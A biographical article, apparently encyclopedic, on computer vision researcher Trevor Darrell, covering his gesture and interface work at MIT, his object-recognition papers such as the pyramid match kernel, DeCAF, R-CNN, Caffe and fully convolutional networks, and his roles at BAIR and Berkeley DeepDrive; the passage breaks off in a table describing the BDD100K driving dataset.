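# Trevor Darrell: Career of a Computer Vision Researcher, from the MIT Media Lab to Berkeley AI Research

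## How did Darrell train, and what did he do before Berkeley?

Trevor Darrell is an American computer scientist and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He works on computer vision, the study of how computers can extract information from images and video. He received his PhD from the MIT Media Lab in 1996 and taught at MIT from 1999 to 2008. At Berkeley, he co-founded the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab (BAIR) and Berkeley DeepDrive, a company-funded research programme on automated driving.

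Some terms recur in accounts of Darrell's work. An image feature is a list of numbers describing all or part of an image, which a program can use to compare or classify images. Object detection means finding which objects are in an image and drawing a box around each. Semantic segmentation means labelling every pixel with the kind of thing it shows, such as road, person or sky. A convolutional network is a neural network that learns small filters from examples and applies each one across the whole image. These networks became dominant in computer vision only after 2012, and the systems Darrell built before 2008 mostly used other methods.

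### Pennsylvania and the master's thesis

Darrell began working in computer vision as an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania, where he did research in Ruzena Bajcsy's GRASP robotics laboratory, according to CITRIS, a University of California technology institute. He earned a bachelor's degree (BSE) in 1988. In his PhD thesis, *Perceptive Agents with Attentive Interfaces* (1996), he thanks Bajcsy as his first mentor in the field and credits her with interesting him in active vision, in which a program moves the camera to get the information it needs. *Curriculum Vitae of Trevor J. Darrell* (2012) lists a 1987 paper, published before he graduated, on a tool for putting figures into typeset documents, and a 1988 paper with K. Wohn on estimating a scene's depth from camera focus.

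He then moved to the MIT Media Lab, where Alex Pentland supervised his master's and doctoral work. His master's thesis, *Integrated Descriptions for Vision* (Darrell, 1990), addresses the problem of dividing an image into its parts. A program could estimate a coffee mug's shape from the pixels that belong to it, or find those pixels from the shape, but it starts with neither. Darrell's method begins with many guesses, each a simple shape fitted to a small patch of the image, and then alternates between refitting the shapes and discarding the unproductive ones.

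What decides whether a shape stays is the length of the resulting description. For an image $D$ and a model $M$, the program looks for the model that minimises

$$-\log_2 P(M) - \log_2 P(D \mid M),$$

where the first term is the number of bits needed to state the model and the second is the number needed to state how the image departs from it. Without the first term the best answer would be useless, since a separate shape for every pixel fits any image perfectly. Darrell tested the method mainly on range images, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a brightness, with only a few ordinary intensity images.

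Sources disagree about when Darrell received his master's degree. His master's thesis is dated September 1990. The title page of his PhD thesis, his CV and an MIT Media Lab biography all give 1991, while CITRIS gives 1992. The best-supported year is 1991, because Darrell used it in both his PhD thesis and his CV.

### Gestures and ALIVE

At the Media Lab, Darrell's research came to focus mainly on people, particularly how a computer might respond to their movements in real time. In *Space-Time Gestures*, a paper for the vision conference CVPR, Darrell and Pentland (1993) described a program that recognises hand gestures by matching video to stored views. It used stored views because fitting a three-dimensional model of the hand, with all its joints, to live video was too hard and too slow.

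The program described in the PhD thesis keeps a set of small pictures of the hand in different poses. It slides each picture across every new video frame and computes a normalised correlation, a score for how well two patterns of light and dark match regardless of overall brightness. The best match gives the hand's position. The full list of scores, one for each stored picture, describes the hand's pose, because a hand halfway between two stored poses gets a middling score on both. The program represents a gesture as a sequence of these lists and compares the latest sequence with the ones in its memory.

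Nobody waves at exactly the same speed twice, so the comparison has to tolerate differences in timing. Darrell and Pentland borrowed dynamic time warping from speech recognition, a technique that stretches one sequence to fit another. Let $D_{i,j}$ be the distance between the scores in observed frame $i$ and those in frame $j$ of the stored gesture. The lowest cost of aligning everything from those two frames onward is

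$$C_{i,j} = D_{i,j} + \min(C_{i+1,j+1},\; C_{i+1,j},\; C_{i,j+1}).$$

The bracketed options are to step forward in both sequences or in only one. The program fixes the end of the gesture at the current frame and leaves its start free, so the user does not have to signal when a gesture begins.

The program also gathered its own pictures. After a user marked the hand in the first frame, it stored the current view as a new one whenever the best score fell below 0.7. On special correlation hardware, an exhaustive search through 40 views took 200 to 300 milliseconds. Predicting which views were likely to come next cut this to under 100 milliseconds, which was fast enough for an interface. Darrell and Pentland stressed in a follow-up, *Classifying Hand Gestures with a View-based Distributed Representation*, that the method needed only a conventional camera, with no gloves or other sensors.

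The stored views showed a particular user's hand, so Darrell conceded that the method could not be expected to generalise across users, and he proposed using it only where the user's identity was already known. Changes in the direction of the light or the camera could also disrupt the matching. The hand had to be large in the picture, filling an eighth to a quarter of the frame in his tests, which is awkward if the person is walking about a room.

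ALIVE, the Artificial Life Interactive Video Environment, gave up that fine detail to follow the whole body. The user stood in a space about 16 feet square, facing a 10-foot screen that worked like a mirror and showed the user in a computer-drawn world with animated creatures. Users wore no special equipment, although virtual reality at the time usually required goggles, gloves and a cable. *The ALIVE system* (Maes, Darrell and colleagues, 1997) describes the finished project. Pattie Maes supervised the work on the creatures, Bruce Blumberg built the behaviour of the hamster and the dog, and Darrell wrote the first version of the vision software.

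That software first measured the average colour of each background pixel, and how much that colour normally varied, with nobody in the room. It treated pixels that later fell outside their normal range as the user's silhouette. It took the highest point above the silhouette's centre as the head. To find a hand, it searched along the side of the outline and took the highest point if that was above the shoulder, or otherwise the point furthest out. To find how far away the user was standing, it calculated where a line from the camera through the bottom of the silhouette met the floor. The tracking ran about ten times a second.

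A puppet could then walk off in the direction the user pointed and come back when the user waved. Patting the dog lowered a variable for its need for attention, which made it less inclined to seek company. The same gesture could therefore have different effects at different times.

Thousands of people tried ALIVE at exhibitions between 1993 and 1995, and some turned cartwheels in front of it. Maes and colleagues report that the great majority enjoyed it, but they base this on watching people at public shows, not on a controlled comparison with goggles. They also report that users tolerated a virtual creature that missed a wave, since an animal might not have seen it, but would have been annoyed by a virtual switch that failed in the same way. An imperfect vision system could therefore be good enough if the designer used it to control something whose mistakes users would accept.

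ALIVE still needed a fixed background and a user who normally faced the screen. Some people got confused when they walked forwards or backwards, because the camera pointed down from above the screen and showed this as movement down or up. Images of faces were too coarse for the system to follow expressions.

### The PhD thesis

In his doctoral thesis, subtitled *learning and vision for man-machine systems*, Darrell tried to get close-up views of hands and faces in a room like ALIVE's. A wide-angle camera could find a person but didn't show hands in enough detail to interpret, so he added a motorised camera with a narrow field of view. That camera could view only one small area at a time, so the system had to decide where to point it next. Darrell argued that any vision system that deals with people should have this kind of attention and should learn it from experience.

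He modeled the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, which describes how to choose actions when the true state of the world is hidden. The hidden part is whatever the narrow camera is not pointing at. The system can either look at a particular body part or declare that the target gesture is present. It gets a reward only when it makes that final declaration, and reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, passes credit back to the camera movements that led up to it. The system can therefore learn to look at the right hand when the right arm is extended.

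Darrell tried this on nine targets, including a smiling face, a surprised face and various combinations of pointing and open hands. Accuracy passed 95 per cent once the system had done enough initial exploration. He ran this experiment off-line, on output he had collected from the vision programs, so the results are weaker evidence about live use. The working version stored its whole history in memory, which limited real-time runs to about 30 minutes.

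### Interval Research

In 1996 Darrell joined the research staff of Interval Research, a private laboratory in Palo Alto, California, to work on vision-based interfaces for consumer applications. He kept his ties to the Media Lab. A joint report, *Perceptually-driven Avatars and Interfaces* (Darrell, Basu and colleagues, 1997), used his ideas about attention in controlling virtual characters with one's own body.

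Consumer products would have to work in shops and living rooms, where ALIVE could not because the background isn't fixed. *Method and apparatus for personnel detection and tracking*, an Interval patent by Darrell, Gordon and colleagues, describes a tracker that follows a person's head by combining depth estimation, colour segmentation and pattern classification. Two side-by-side stereo cameras record the same point at slightly different positions, and the program uses the size of the shift to calculate distance. It can then separate a nearby figure from whatever is moving behind it. Within that figure, it uses skin colour to find likely body parts and a face detector to identify which one is the face.

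The tracker combines face detection, colour and depth because they fail at different times. If someone turns away, the face detector may lose them, but the program can still follow them by colour and depth. It could confuse two people by colour alone, but can often use depth to tell them apart. Darrell and colleagues describe the combination as robust to unknown backgrounds, crowds and quick changes of pose. In 1998 they published the tracker at CVPR and used it in a "virtual mirror", a display that tracked the viewer's face in real time.

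The tracker did less than the Media Lab systems had. It found and followed heads, but none of its three modules interpreted gestures. It had no model of torso shape and no Kalman filter, the standard tool for predicting where a moving target will be next.

### The Vision Interface Group at MIT

Darrell returned to MIT as an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer science in 1999 and became an associate professor in 2003. He led the Vision Interface Group, first at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and then at its successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In the abstract for *Visual Recognition and Tracking for Perceptive Interfaces*, a talk he gave at Microsoft Research in 2006, he wrote that "devices should be perceptive". He wanted computers to respond to gesture and body language in conversation, robots to recognise common objects,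 and phones to search for information using a picture.

Much of the group's work concerned the signals people give each other while talking. With Louis-Philippe Morency and others, Darrell published methods for tracking head position from stereo video, then for recognising nods in conversation with a robot, and later for detecting when a speaker looks away. A 2002 project, *Look-to-Talk*, tested an interface that took account of where the user was looking. Context mattered here, as it had in ALIVE. Morency's thesis used the state of a dialogue to help recognise gestures, on the idea that a nod is more likely just after a question.

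The group also worked on sound. When several people are talking in a room, it is hard to tell who said what from a microphone alone. With John Fisher and others, Darrell built statistical models that matched sounds to movement in the image to work out who was speaking. Other projects used cameras to help microphone arrays locate a voice, or combined sound with lip-reading to recognize speech. Kate Saenko worked on the lip-reading with the speech researcher James Glass. Cameras and microphones that are always on raise privacy concerns, which Darrell, Mark Ackerman and Daniel Weitzner discussed in a 2001 article, *Privacy in Context*.

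From about 2004, the group spent more of its time on object recognition. Tom Yeh worked on searching the web with mobile phone photographs, and in 2005 Kristen Grauman and Darrell published the pyramid match kernel, a fast way to compare sets of image features. Work on object recognition mattered more to Darrell's later reputation than the interfaces did.

He also advised the US military's research agency, DARPA, as a member of its Information Science and Technology (ISAT) study group from 2003 to 2007. Darrell lists studies there on future command, adaptive systems and "data taming", and in 2007 he chaired one on the use of persistent operational surveillance.

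Darrell's CV lists eleven completed MIT doctorates that he supervised, one jointly with Michael Collins. Six of the eleven students had already written master's theses with him. The posts in the table are the ones Darrell listed in 2012.

| Student | PhD completed | Thesis title | Post listed in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Shakhnarovich | October 2005 | *Learning Features for Visual Classification* | Assistant professor, TTI-Chicago |
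| Ali Rahimi | October 2005 | *Learning to Transform Time Series with a Few Examples* | Intel Research, Berkeley |
| Kevin Wilson | August 2006 | *Learning Uncertainty Models for Audiovisual Speech Source Localization in Real-World Environments* | Mitsubishi Electric Research Labs |
| Leonid Taycher | August 2006 | *Statistical methods for dynamic visual processing* | Google, Boston |
| Kristen Grauman | August 2006 | *Matching sets of features for efficient retrieval and recognition* | Assistant professor, University of Texas at Austin |
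| Louis-Philippe Morency | October 2006 | *Dialogue Context and Visual Gesture Recognition* | Research assistant professor, University of Southern California |
| Sy Bor Wang | August 2008 | *Detecting Communication Errors from visual cues during the system's conversational turn* | Trimble Navigation |
| Tom Yeh | May 2009 | *Situated Mobile Media Search* | Assistant professor, University of Colorado Boulder |
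| Ariadna Quattoni (joint) | May 2009 | *Transfer Learning Algorithms for Image Classification* | Postdoc, Barcelona |
| Mario Christoudias | June 2009 | *Co-training for Multimodal Gesture Recognition* | Postdoc, MIT and EPFL |
| Kate Saenko | August 2009 | *Image Sense Disambiguation* | Assistant professor, University of Massachusetts |

The last four finished after Darrell had left MIT in 2008 for Berkeley and the neighbouring International Computer Science Institute (ICSI).

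## Which research made his name, and how was it honoured?

Darrell is best known for work on recognising objects in images, most of it published between 2005 and 2015. In those years the field moved from hand-designed image features to features that neural networks learn from data. Darrell co-wrote well-known papers on both kinds of features, usually with a student or junior colleague as first author.

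### The pyramid match kernel

In the mid-2000s, many recognition programs represented an image as a set of local features, one for each distinctive patch. These sets are hard to compare because the features have no natural order and their number varies, from 14 to 4,118 per image in one collection of photographs. The obvious method compares every feature in one image with every feature in the other, so doubling the number of features in each image quadruples the work.

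Grauman and Darrell (2005), in *The Pyramid Match Kernel*, found a way to avoid comparing individual features. Kristen Grauman, then Darrell's doctoral student at MIT, was the first author. Their program divides the space of possible features into bins and counts how many features from each image fall into each bin. If a bin holds three features from one image and two from the other, that makes two matches. The program then doubles the width of the bins and counts again. Wider bins pick up pairs that lie further apart, so a match that first appears there is worth less. If $I_i$ is the total number of matches at level $i$, and $I_{-1}=0$, the score is

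$$\sum_{i=0}^{L} \frac{1}{2^i}\,(I_i - I_{i-1}).$$

The subtraction leaves only the new matches at each level.

For the sets {1, 4} and {2, 5}, with bins starting at zero, a bin width of 1 separates all four numbers, so there are no matches. With width 2, the numbers 4 and 5 share a bin, adding one match. With width 4, the numbers 1 and 2 also share a bin, adding another. The score is 0 × 1 + 1 × ½ + 1 × ¼ = 0.75. To keep sets from scoring higher just because they are large, the program divides this by the geometric mean of the scores each set gets when matched with itself. Here that mean is 2, so the final score is 0.375, compared with 1 for identical sets.

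In this example, the numbers 1 and 2 are as close as 4 and 5, but they match a level later because a bin boundary falls between them. Grauman and Darrell reduced this weakness by shifting the bins at random and adding the scores from several pyramids.

The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of features. Grauman and Darrell also proved that the score is positive-definite, which guarantees a single best solution when a support vector machine (SVM) uses it. SVMs, then a standard kind of classifier, look for the boundary that best separates two classes. The score also doesn't penalize unmatched features, which helps when the object is against a cluttered background.

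In tests on random points, the approximate matches were on average within 9 per cent of the best possible ones. The method's main advantage was speed. On ETH-80, a set of object photographs, it recognised 83 per cent of objects, against 85 per cent for a competing method whose computing time grew with the cube of the number of features. On Caltech-101, a harder collection of 101 kinds of object, it reached 43 per cent after training on 30 images of each kind, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. In the 2007 journal version of *The Pyramid Match Kernel*, Grauman and Darrell added bounds on the error and used the method to estimate human poses and the publication dates of documents.

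The method ignored where features lay in the image. In 2006 Svetlana Lazebnik, Cordelia Schmid and Jean Ponce adapted it to include location by dividing the image into ever finer grids. Their "spatial pyramid" became a common part of recognition systems until learned features overtook it, in work that Darrell co-wrote.

### Adapting to new kinds of image

A program trained to recognise mugs in an online shop's photographs may fail on a mug seen through a cheap webcam. The lighting, background and resolution all differ, so the same object produces different features. Kate Saenko, Brian Kulis, Mario Fritz and Darrell addressed this problem, known as domain adaptation, in *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (2010). Saenko had finished her MIT doctorate with Darrell the year before.

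They learned a new way to measure the distance between images. The training data included pairs of images from the two sources, some showing the same kind of object and some showing different kinds. For features $x$ and $y$, the program learns a matrix $W$ for the distance

$$d_W(x,y) = (x-y)^{T} W (x-y),$$

so that it is small for pairs of the same kind and large for the others. Differences that come only from the camera or the background then count for less. Since the program learns one general correction, it can apply it to kinds of object for which it has no labelled examples from the new source.

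This version treats both sources symmetrically, which limits the changes it can correct. Darrell lists a 2011 follow-up with Kulis and Saenko that used asymmetric transforms. The 2010 paper also introduced a test collection, later called Office, with 31 kinds of object photographed for Amazon's website, with a webcam and with a digital SLR camera. Researchers kept using the collection after neural networks had replaced the original method. Darrell's group also kept working on the problem. *Tent* (2021), which he co-wrote, adapts a trained network using the unlabelled images it processes in use.

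### DeCAF

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition in classifying photographs with a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled images. Most vision tasks had far less data, and a network that large would memorise a small training set, so it was unclear how much the result would help with other problems.

Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) tested this in *DeCAF* by training a network of the same design on ImageNet and then freezing it. They ran images from other collections through the network and recorded the activity of one of its last hidden layers, before the network chose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They then trained an ordinary classifier using those numbers as each image's feature.

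On Caltech-101, again with 30 training images of each kind, the best version reached 86.9 per cent. The previous best method, which combined five hand-designed features, reached 84.3 per cent, and the pyramid match kernel had reached 43 per cent eight years earlier. The comparison isn't quite even, as Donahue and colleagues acknowledged, because the older methods had no access to a million outside photographs. But training on those photographs also had a practical attraction, since one group could do the computationally demanding work and everyone else could reuse the result.

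Features from an earlier layer did much worse, at 77.1 per cent or less. Donahue and colleagues plotted features from a late layer and found that indoor and outdoor scenes formed separate clusters, although nobody had trained the network to tell them apart. They also reported gains over conventional features on bird species, scenes and the Office collection, and released the code and the trained network.

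Researchers soon moved from frozen features to fine-tuning, in which they continue training the whole network on the new task. Later networks also learned from unlabelled images, or from images paired with text, whereas DeCAF had depended on ImageNet's labels.

### R-CNN

Object detection is harder than classification, because a program has to find each object as well as name it. Progress on the standard test, PASCAL VOC, had slowed between 2010 and 2012. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, introduced R-CNN, short for "regions with CNN features", which turns detection into many small classification problems:

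1. An existing program, selective search, proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object of any kind.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels, whatever its original shape.
3. A convolutional network turns each region into a list of 4,096 numbers.
4. A separate SVM for each kind of object scores every region.
5. Where high-scoring regions of the same kind overlap heavily, the program keeps only the best one.

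Ross Girshick and his co-authors trained the network in two stages because PASCAL VOC had too few labelled boxes to train it from scratch. They first trained it to classify ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned it on regions of PASCAL VOC images. Fine-tuning added 8 percentage points to its mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms.

R-CNN scored 53.7 per cent on the 2010 version of PASCAL VOC. A system that used the same region proposals but described them with hand-designed features in a spatial pyramid scored 35.1 per cent. R-CNN also had a final step that corrected the position of its boxes, but it scored 50.2 per cent without that step, so the gap must come mostly from how the two systems described and classified the regions. On the 2012 version, R-CNN reached 53.3 per cent, a relative improvement of more than 30 per cent on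 the previous best result.

R-CNN was slow by later standards. Proposing regions and computing their features took 13 seconds per image on a graphics processor and 53 seconds on an ordinary processor, because the network ran separately on about 2,000 overlapping pieces of the image. In *Fast R-CNN* (2015), Girshick ran the main part of the network once per image and shared the result among the regions. A later version, *Faster R-CNN*, replaced selective search with a learned network, and detectors such as YOLO dropped the separate proposal stage. Many newer detectors use transformers, the type of network behind language models.

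### Caffe

R-CNN ran on Caffe, a software framework that Yangqing Jia began as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The DeCAF team had written its own framework, mostly in Python, which processed about 40 images a second on an eight-core machine. Caffe was written in C++ and could use a GPU. In *Caffe* (2014), Jia, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues reported that it could process more than 40 million images a day on a single GPU. DeCAF's rate comes to about 3.5 million a day, though on different hardware.

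Its design made networks easy to change and share. Users described a network layer by layer in a text file, without writing new code. Each type of layer had one routine for computing its output and another for passing errors back during training, so users could combine layers freely. The same description ran on an ordinary processor or a GPU. Researchers could publish the text file with the trained weights so that others could reproduce or fine-tune the network.

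Caffe suited networks with a fixed structure but was less convenient once researchers wanted networks whose structure varied with the input. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch largely displaced it. Jia later led work at Facebook on a successor, Caffe2, which became part of PyTorch in 2018.

### Fully convolutional networks

Jonathan Long, Evan Shelhamer and Darrell published *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* in 2015. A classification network gives one label for a whole image. Its early layers preserve information about where things are, but its last layers combine everything into a single list of scores and require images of a fixed size.

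Those last layers are equivalent to filters that cover their entire input. If a program treats them as filters and slides them across a larger image, it gets a grid of scores instead of a single list. A 500 by 500 pixel image, for example, gives a 10 by 10 grid. This lets the network take an image of any size, and neighbouring positions share most of the computation.

A 10 by 10 grid is too coarse to trace the outline of a bicycle. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell therefore added layers that enlarge the grid to the size of the image, and connections that bring in finer detail from earlier layers. They trained the whole network at once, measuring the error at each pixel. The connections to earlier layers raised accuracy by about three percentage points in their validation tests.

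The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union. For each kind of object, it divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number that either the program or the correct answer assigns to that kind. The network averaged 62.2 per cent over all kinds on PASCAL VOC 2012, a relative improvement of about 20 per cent on the previous best. On the 2011 test it scored 62.7 per cent, while Girshick and colleagues had reached 47.9 per cent with an adapted R-CNN.

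In SuperAnnotate's podcast interview *AI talks with Trevor Darrell from UC Berkeley*, Darrell said these networks had "sort of evolved into u-nets". Researchers in Freiburg published U-Net in 2015. It has a more elaborate path back to full resolution, and image generators later adopted the design. For segmentation, transformers and general-purpose models such as Meta's Segment Anything have since overtaken the 2015 network.

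### How much of this was Darrell's work?

The order of authors gives some indication of each person's role. Jeff Donahue and Jia contributed equally to DeCAF, as did Long and Shelhamer to the paper on fully convolutional networks. Jia is the first author on Caffe. Darrell comes last on all three, the usual place in this field for the senior researcher who runs the group. On R-CNN, Girshick is first and Darrell is third of four, before Jitendra Malik, another Berkeley professor. Grauman was the first author of the pyramid match paper and presented it, according to Hodges (2017), in *Kristen Grauman Wins Award for Influential Computer Vision Paper*.

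Darrell's account fits this. He told SuperAnnotate that working with strong students lets him "operate at a high level often" and sometimes go deep into a technical problem. He also said other laboratories were making similar efforts at the time. Authorship suggests that he mostly supervised this work and chose problems and people well, though it can't establish who first had a given idea. Jia, Long and Sergey Karayev, all later members of the Caffe team, were already publishing with him by 2011, before Krizhevsky's result changed the field.

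### Prizes

The Computer Vision Foundation, a non-profit that co-sponsors the field's main conferences, lists six of the 13 honours in the table below among its published award winners. *The Helmholtz Prize*, from the IEEE PAMI Technical Committee, confirms the 2017 award for the pyramid match kernel, one of seven papers honoured that year. A speaker biography from the Embedded Vision Summit lists the three test-of-time awards of 2024, given to older papers that proved influential. The best-paper awards from 2005 to 2008 come from Darrell's own CV.

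| Year | Awarding body | Honour | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | International Conference on Multimodal Interfaces (ICMI) | Best paper | *Contextual Recognition of Head Gestures* |
| 2006 | ICMI | Best paper | *Recognizing Gaze Aversion Gestures in Embodied Conversational Discourse* |
| 2008 | IEEE Workshop on Internet Vision | Best paper | *Autotagging Facebook* |
| 2013 | IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation | Best cognitive robotics paper | *Using Robotic Exploratory Procedures to Learn the Meaning of Haptic Adjectives* |
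| 2015 | CVPR | Best paper, honourable mention | Fully convolutional networks |
| 2016 | NAACL, a computational linguistics conference | Best paper | *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* |
| 2017 | IEEE PAMI Technical Committee | Helmholtz Prize | The pyramid match kernel |
| 2017 | IEEE PAMI Technical Committee | Mark Everingham Prize | Caffe |
| 2024 | CVPR | Longuet-Higgins Prize | R-CNN |
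| 2024 | International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) | Test of Time Award | DeCAF |
| 2024 | ACM Special Interest Group on Multimedia (SIGMM) | Test of Time Award | Caffe |
| 2025 | CVPR | Longuet-Higgins Prize | Fully convolutional networks |
| 2025 | CVPR | Best paper, honourable mention | *Navigation World Models* |

The eight-person Caffe team won the Everingham Prize, which honours service to other researchers, for software that let others "use, train and share deep convolutional neural networks". *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* shared the 2025 Longuet-Higgins Prize with a Google paper co-written by Jia, a member of the Caffe team.

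All of these honours are for joint work. The Foundation also lists awards to individuals. Darrell is not among those winners through 2025, but several of his co-authors are. Malik received the committee's Distinguished Researcher Award in 2013, and Grauman, Girshick and Judy Hoffman of the DeCAF team each won its Young Researcher Award.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

ML Anthology's publication index, *Darrell, Trevor*, lists 28 papers from 2025 and six from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. Many concern vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Darrell's co-authors have tried to reduce these models' false descriptions of images and tested whether they can find relevant pictures in a large collection. Other work concerns robots. *Navigation World Models*, a collaboration with Meta and New York University, presents a model trained to predict what a moving camera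 will see next, so that a robot can try routes in simulation before choosing one.

In *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys* (2026), Dantong Niu, Yuvan Sharma and colleagues trained robots to grasp toys assembled at random from spheres, cuboids, cylinders and rings. The robots then succeeded in 67 per cent of real-world attempts to pick up a standard set of household items they had never practised on. The vision system mattered as much as the toys, because it built its description from the part of the image containing the target object, so an unfamiliar background had less effect. A robot that fails in a third of attempts is still far from reliable, but the result suggests that training objects need not look much like the things a robot will handle.

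Image generators gain abilities faster than researchers write tests for them. For *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2026), Jiaxin Ge, Grace Luo and colleagues therefore built a test from what people were actually asking for, assembling more than 31,000 prompts from social media posts about OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator. The prompts included tasks missing from existing tests, such as translating a product label or drawing a receipt that adds up to a given total. The new test separated the leading models from weaker ones more clearly than older tests did. However, people tend to post surprising successes and failures, so the collection probably over-represents unusual requests.

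## How did he help build BAIR and Berkeley DeepDrive?

When Darrell left MIT for Berkeley in 2008, he became head of what CITRIS called the "new Computer Vision Group" at ICSI and an associate adjunct professor at the university. Princeton University's *Large-scale detector adaptation and other recent results*, a notice for one of his talks, describes a single research group spread over the two sites. Darrell led the ICSI group until 2014, according to another talk notice, the Pioneer Centre for AI's *The surprising efficacy of “ungrounded” models*. DeCAF, R-CNN and Caffe date from those years.

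### What the Berkeley titles mean

An adjunct professor at the University of California can be a full-time researcher, although the title often suggests a part-time teacher. The university's *Adjunct Professor Series* (2025) normally requires at least half of an adjunct's base salary to come from sources other than the state's general funds. The post doesn't come with tenure or membership in the Academic Senate, through which faculty share in running the university.

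Darrell became a professor in residence in 2011, according to his CV. The University of California's *Professor of (e.g., Psychology) in Residence Series* (2025) holds professors in residence to the same standards as regular professors in the same department, and they belong to the Senate. They still have no tenure, and the rule about salary is much the same. Even if the appointment has no end date, the university can end it when the funding runs out. The details may have been different when Darrell was appointed.

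The titles mean that his position depended on someone continuing to raise money from outside the state budget. That money could have come from a government grant or a company's gift, so the titles don't show who paid him.

A professor in residence normally has to win a competitive search to become a regular professor, although the campus chancellor can make an exception. Recent biographies call Darrell a professor and place him in both the computer science and electrical engineering divisions. They don't specify which kind of professorship he holds, so it is unclear whether or when he became a regular professor.

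### From BVLC to BAIR

The Berkeley Vision and Learning Center (BVLC) was operating by 2014, when it maintained Caffe. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Caffe Deep Learning Framework* names four of its faculty: Darrell, Jitendra Malik, the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel, and Ren Ng, who founded the camera company Lytro. The centre already had close contact with industry, and companies including Samsung, Intel, Adobe and Yahoo attended one of its retreats.

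BAIR succeeded BVLC in the second half of the 2010s. The Caffe developers recorded the change in a code update, Caffe's *BVLC -> BAIR*. In the acknowledgements, they changed Darrell's title from BVLC's principal investigator to BAIR's, so he had a senior role in both labs. BAIR had a wider scope than BVLC. Robohub's *BAIR Blog* lists its fields as computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, planning and robotics.

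"Co-founder" describes Darrell's role at BAIR more accurately than "founder". Speaker biographies, which speakers usually supply themselves, often credit him alone, saying he "founded and co-leads" the lab, but other sources show that he shared the work. Darrell told SuperAnnotate that Berkeley had nothing of the kind before "the faculty getting together and creating the structure". Malik has the best-documented claim to be another co-founder, since Facebook AI (2019) called him "a founding director of BAIR" when it announced a partnership with the lab. CITRIS's *Pieter Abbeel* lists Abbeel as co-director, but that doesn't establish that he helped found the lab.

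BAIR is also more loosely organised than a typical lab. Darrell called it "an affiliation of faculty at Berkeley who are interested in AI" and said it was one of the ways they dealt with industry. He argued that organising to work with companies also led the professors to work more with each other, so that a student from a vision group and a student from a robotics group might write a paper together. He thought Berkeley was ahead of other universities in this, though he gave no figures. Because BAIR is an affiliation, much of its research does not involve Darrell, so its output is a poor measure of his own.

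Robohub's undated description lists more than two dozen faculty and more than a hundred graduate students at BAIR. In November 2020 BAIR reported over 30 faculty and 200 graduate students and postdocs. Some of the apparent growth comes from counting postdocs. The lab's floor in the Berkeley Way West building, which the designers completed in 2020 according to Education Snapshots' *University of California, Berkeley College of Engineering*, has room for only part of the lab, about 120 students and more than a dozen faculty. The 2020 membership figures may be well out of date, but the lab is still active. BAIR (2026) presented a new class of PhD graduates, whose work ranges from robotics and language models to AI safety and healthcare.

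### How DeepDrive worked

In the mid-2010s, carmakers worried that Google would beat them to the self-driving car. Clark (2016) reported in *Driver's Ed* that Ford, Toyota, Volkswagen, Nvidia, Samsung, Qualcomm and Panasonic were each giving Berkeley $300,000 for AI research. Darrell led the programme, Berkeley DeepDrive, and Abbeel was one of its principal investigators.

The $2.1 million was to support 20 to 30 graduate students a year. If the companies paid that sum annually, it came to $70,000 to $105,000 per student. Each company would then have paid for about three or four students and gained access to the work of all of them.

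Berkeley chose the projects, but the companies could comment on research proposals and meet the people doing the work. They could also use the results in products without negotiating another licence. Darrell described this as "pre-negotiated access to software".

In return, Berkeley kept control over publication. Companies that pay for university research often ask to review the results before publication, which can delay a paper for months. DeepDrive's sponsors had no such right, and Darrell said they could not hold work back for an early patent review either. Abbeel also saw practical benefits for Berkeley's researchers, who might get driving data from the companies and test software on their simulators, and could see whether their ideas were useful outside the university.

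The planned work included recognising objects on the road, predicting what a pedestrian would do, driving on unusual terrain, learning from human drivers and designing chips for vision systems. Some of the money went to Caffe.

Gardner Business Media's *ZF Joins Berkley AI Consortium* reported that the car-parts maker ZF had joined about a year after DeepDrive began, and listed Bosch and Honda alongside the original seven members. Billington (2018) reported that Continental, another parts maker, signed up in August 2018 for five years. Continental's interests included making neural networks faster and protecting AI systems whose failure could endanger people.

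DeepDrive appears to have lasted well beyond that period. Darrell was still co-leading it in 2025, according to his Embedded Vision Summit biography. Another co-director is Wei Zhan, a Berkeley researcher who is also chief scientist at Applied Intuition, a vehicle software company. It is less clear which companies were still funding DeepDrive in 2026, or how much research it was supporting.

Darrell was also faculty director of Partners for Advanced Transportation Technology (PATH), reportedly from 2015 to 2021. This was separate from the post of director, which Tom West held in 2016, according to Clark. DeepDrive drew on Berkeley's transport researchers as well as its computer scientists and electrical engineers.

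### The BDD100K dataset

Darrell told SuperAnnotate that one of DeepDrive's more lasting products might be its driving dataset. He credited Fisher Yu, then a postdoc at Berkeley, with collecting and labelling it. Yu led much of DeepDrive for several years and later became a professor in Zurich. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the dataset and lists Yu as first author and Darrell as last.

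The video came from Nexar, a dashcam company that Darrell advises. Tens of thousands of drivers uploaded it from more than 50,000 trips, mainly in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other populous parts of the United States. Yu and colleagues assembled 100,000 clips of 40 seconds each, or about 1,100 hours. Most clips include readings from location and motion sensors, so researchers can compare the video with the driver's actions.

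The team labelled only the frame at the tenth second of most clips, because each clip contains about 1,200 frames and labelling them all would have been far too much work. It used the most laborious kinds of label only on smaller samples.

| Kind of label | Amount |
|---|---|
| Weather, type of scene and time of day | 100,000 frames |
| Boxes around ten kinds of object | 100,000 frames |
| Lane markings and drivable areas | 100,000 frames |
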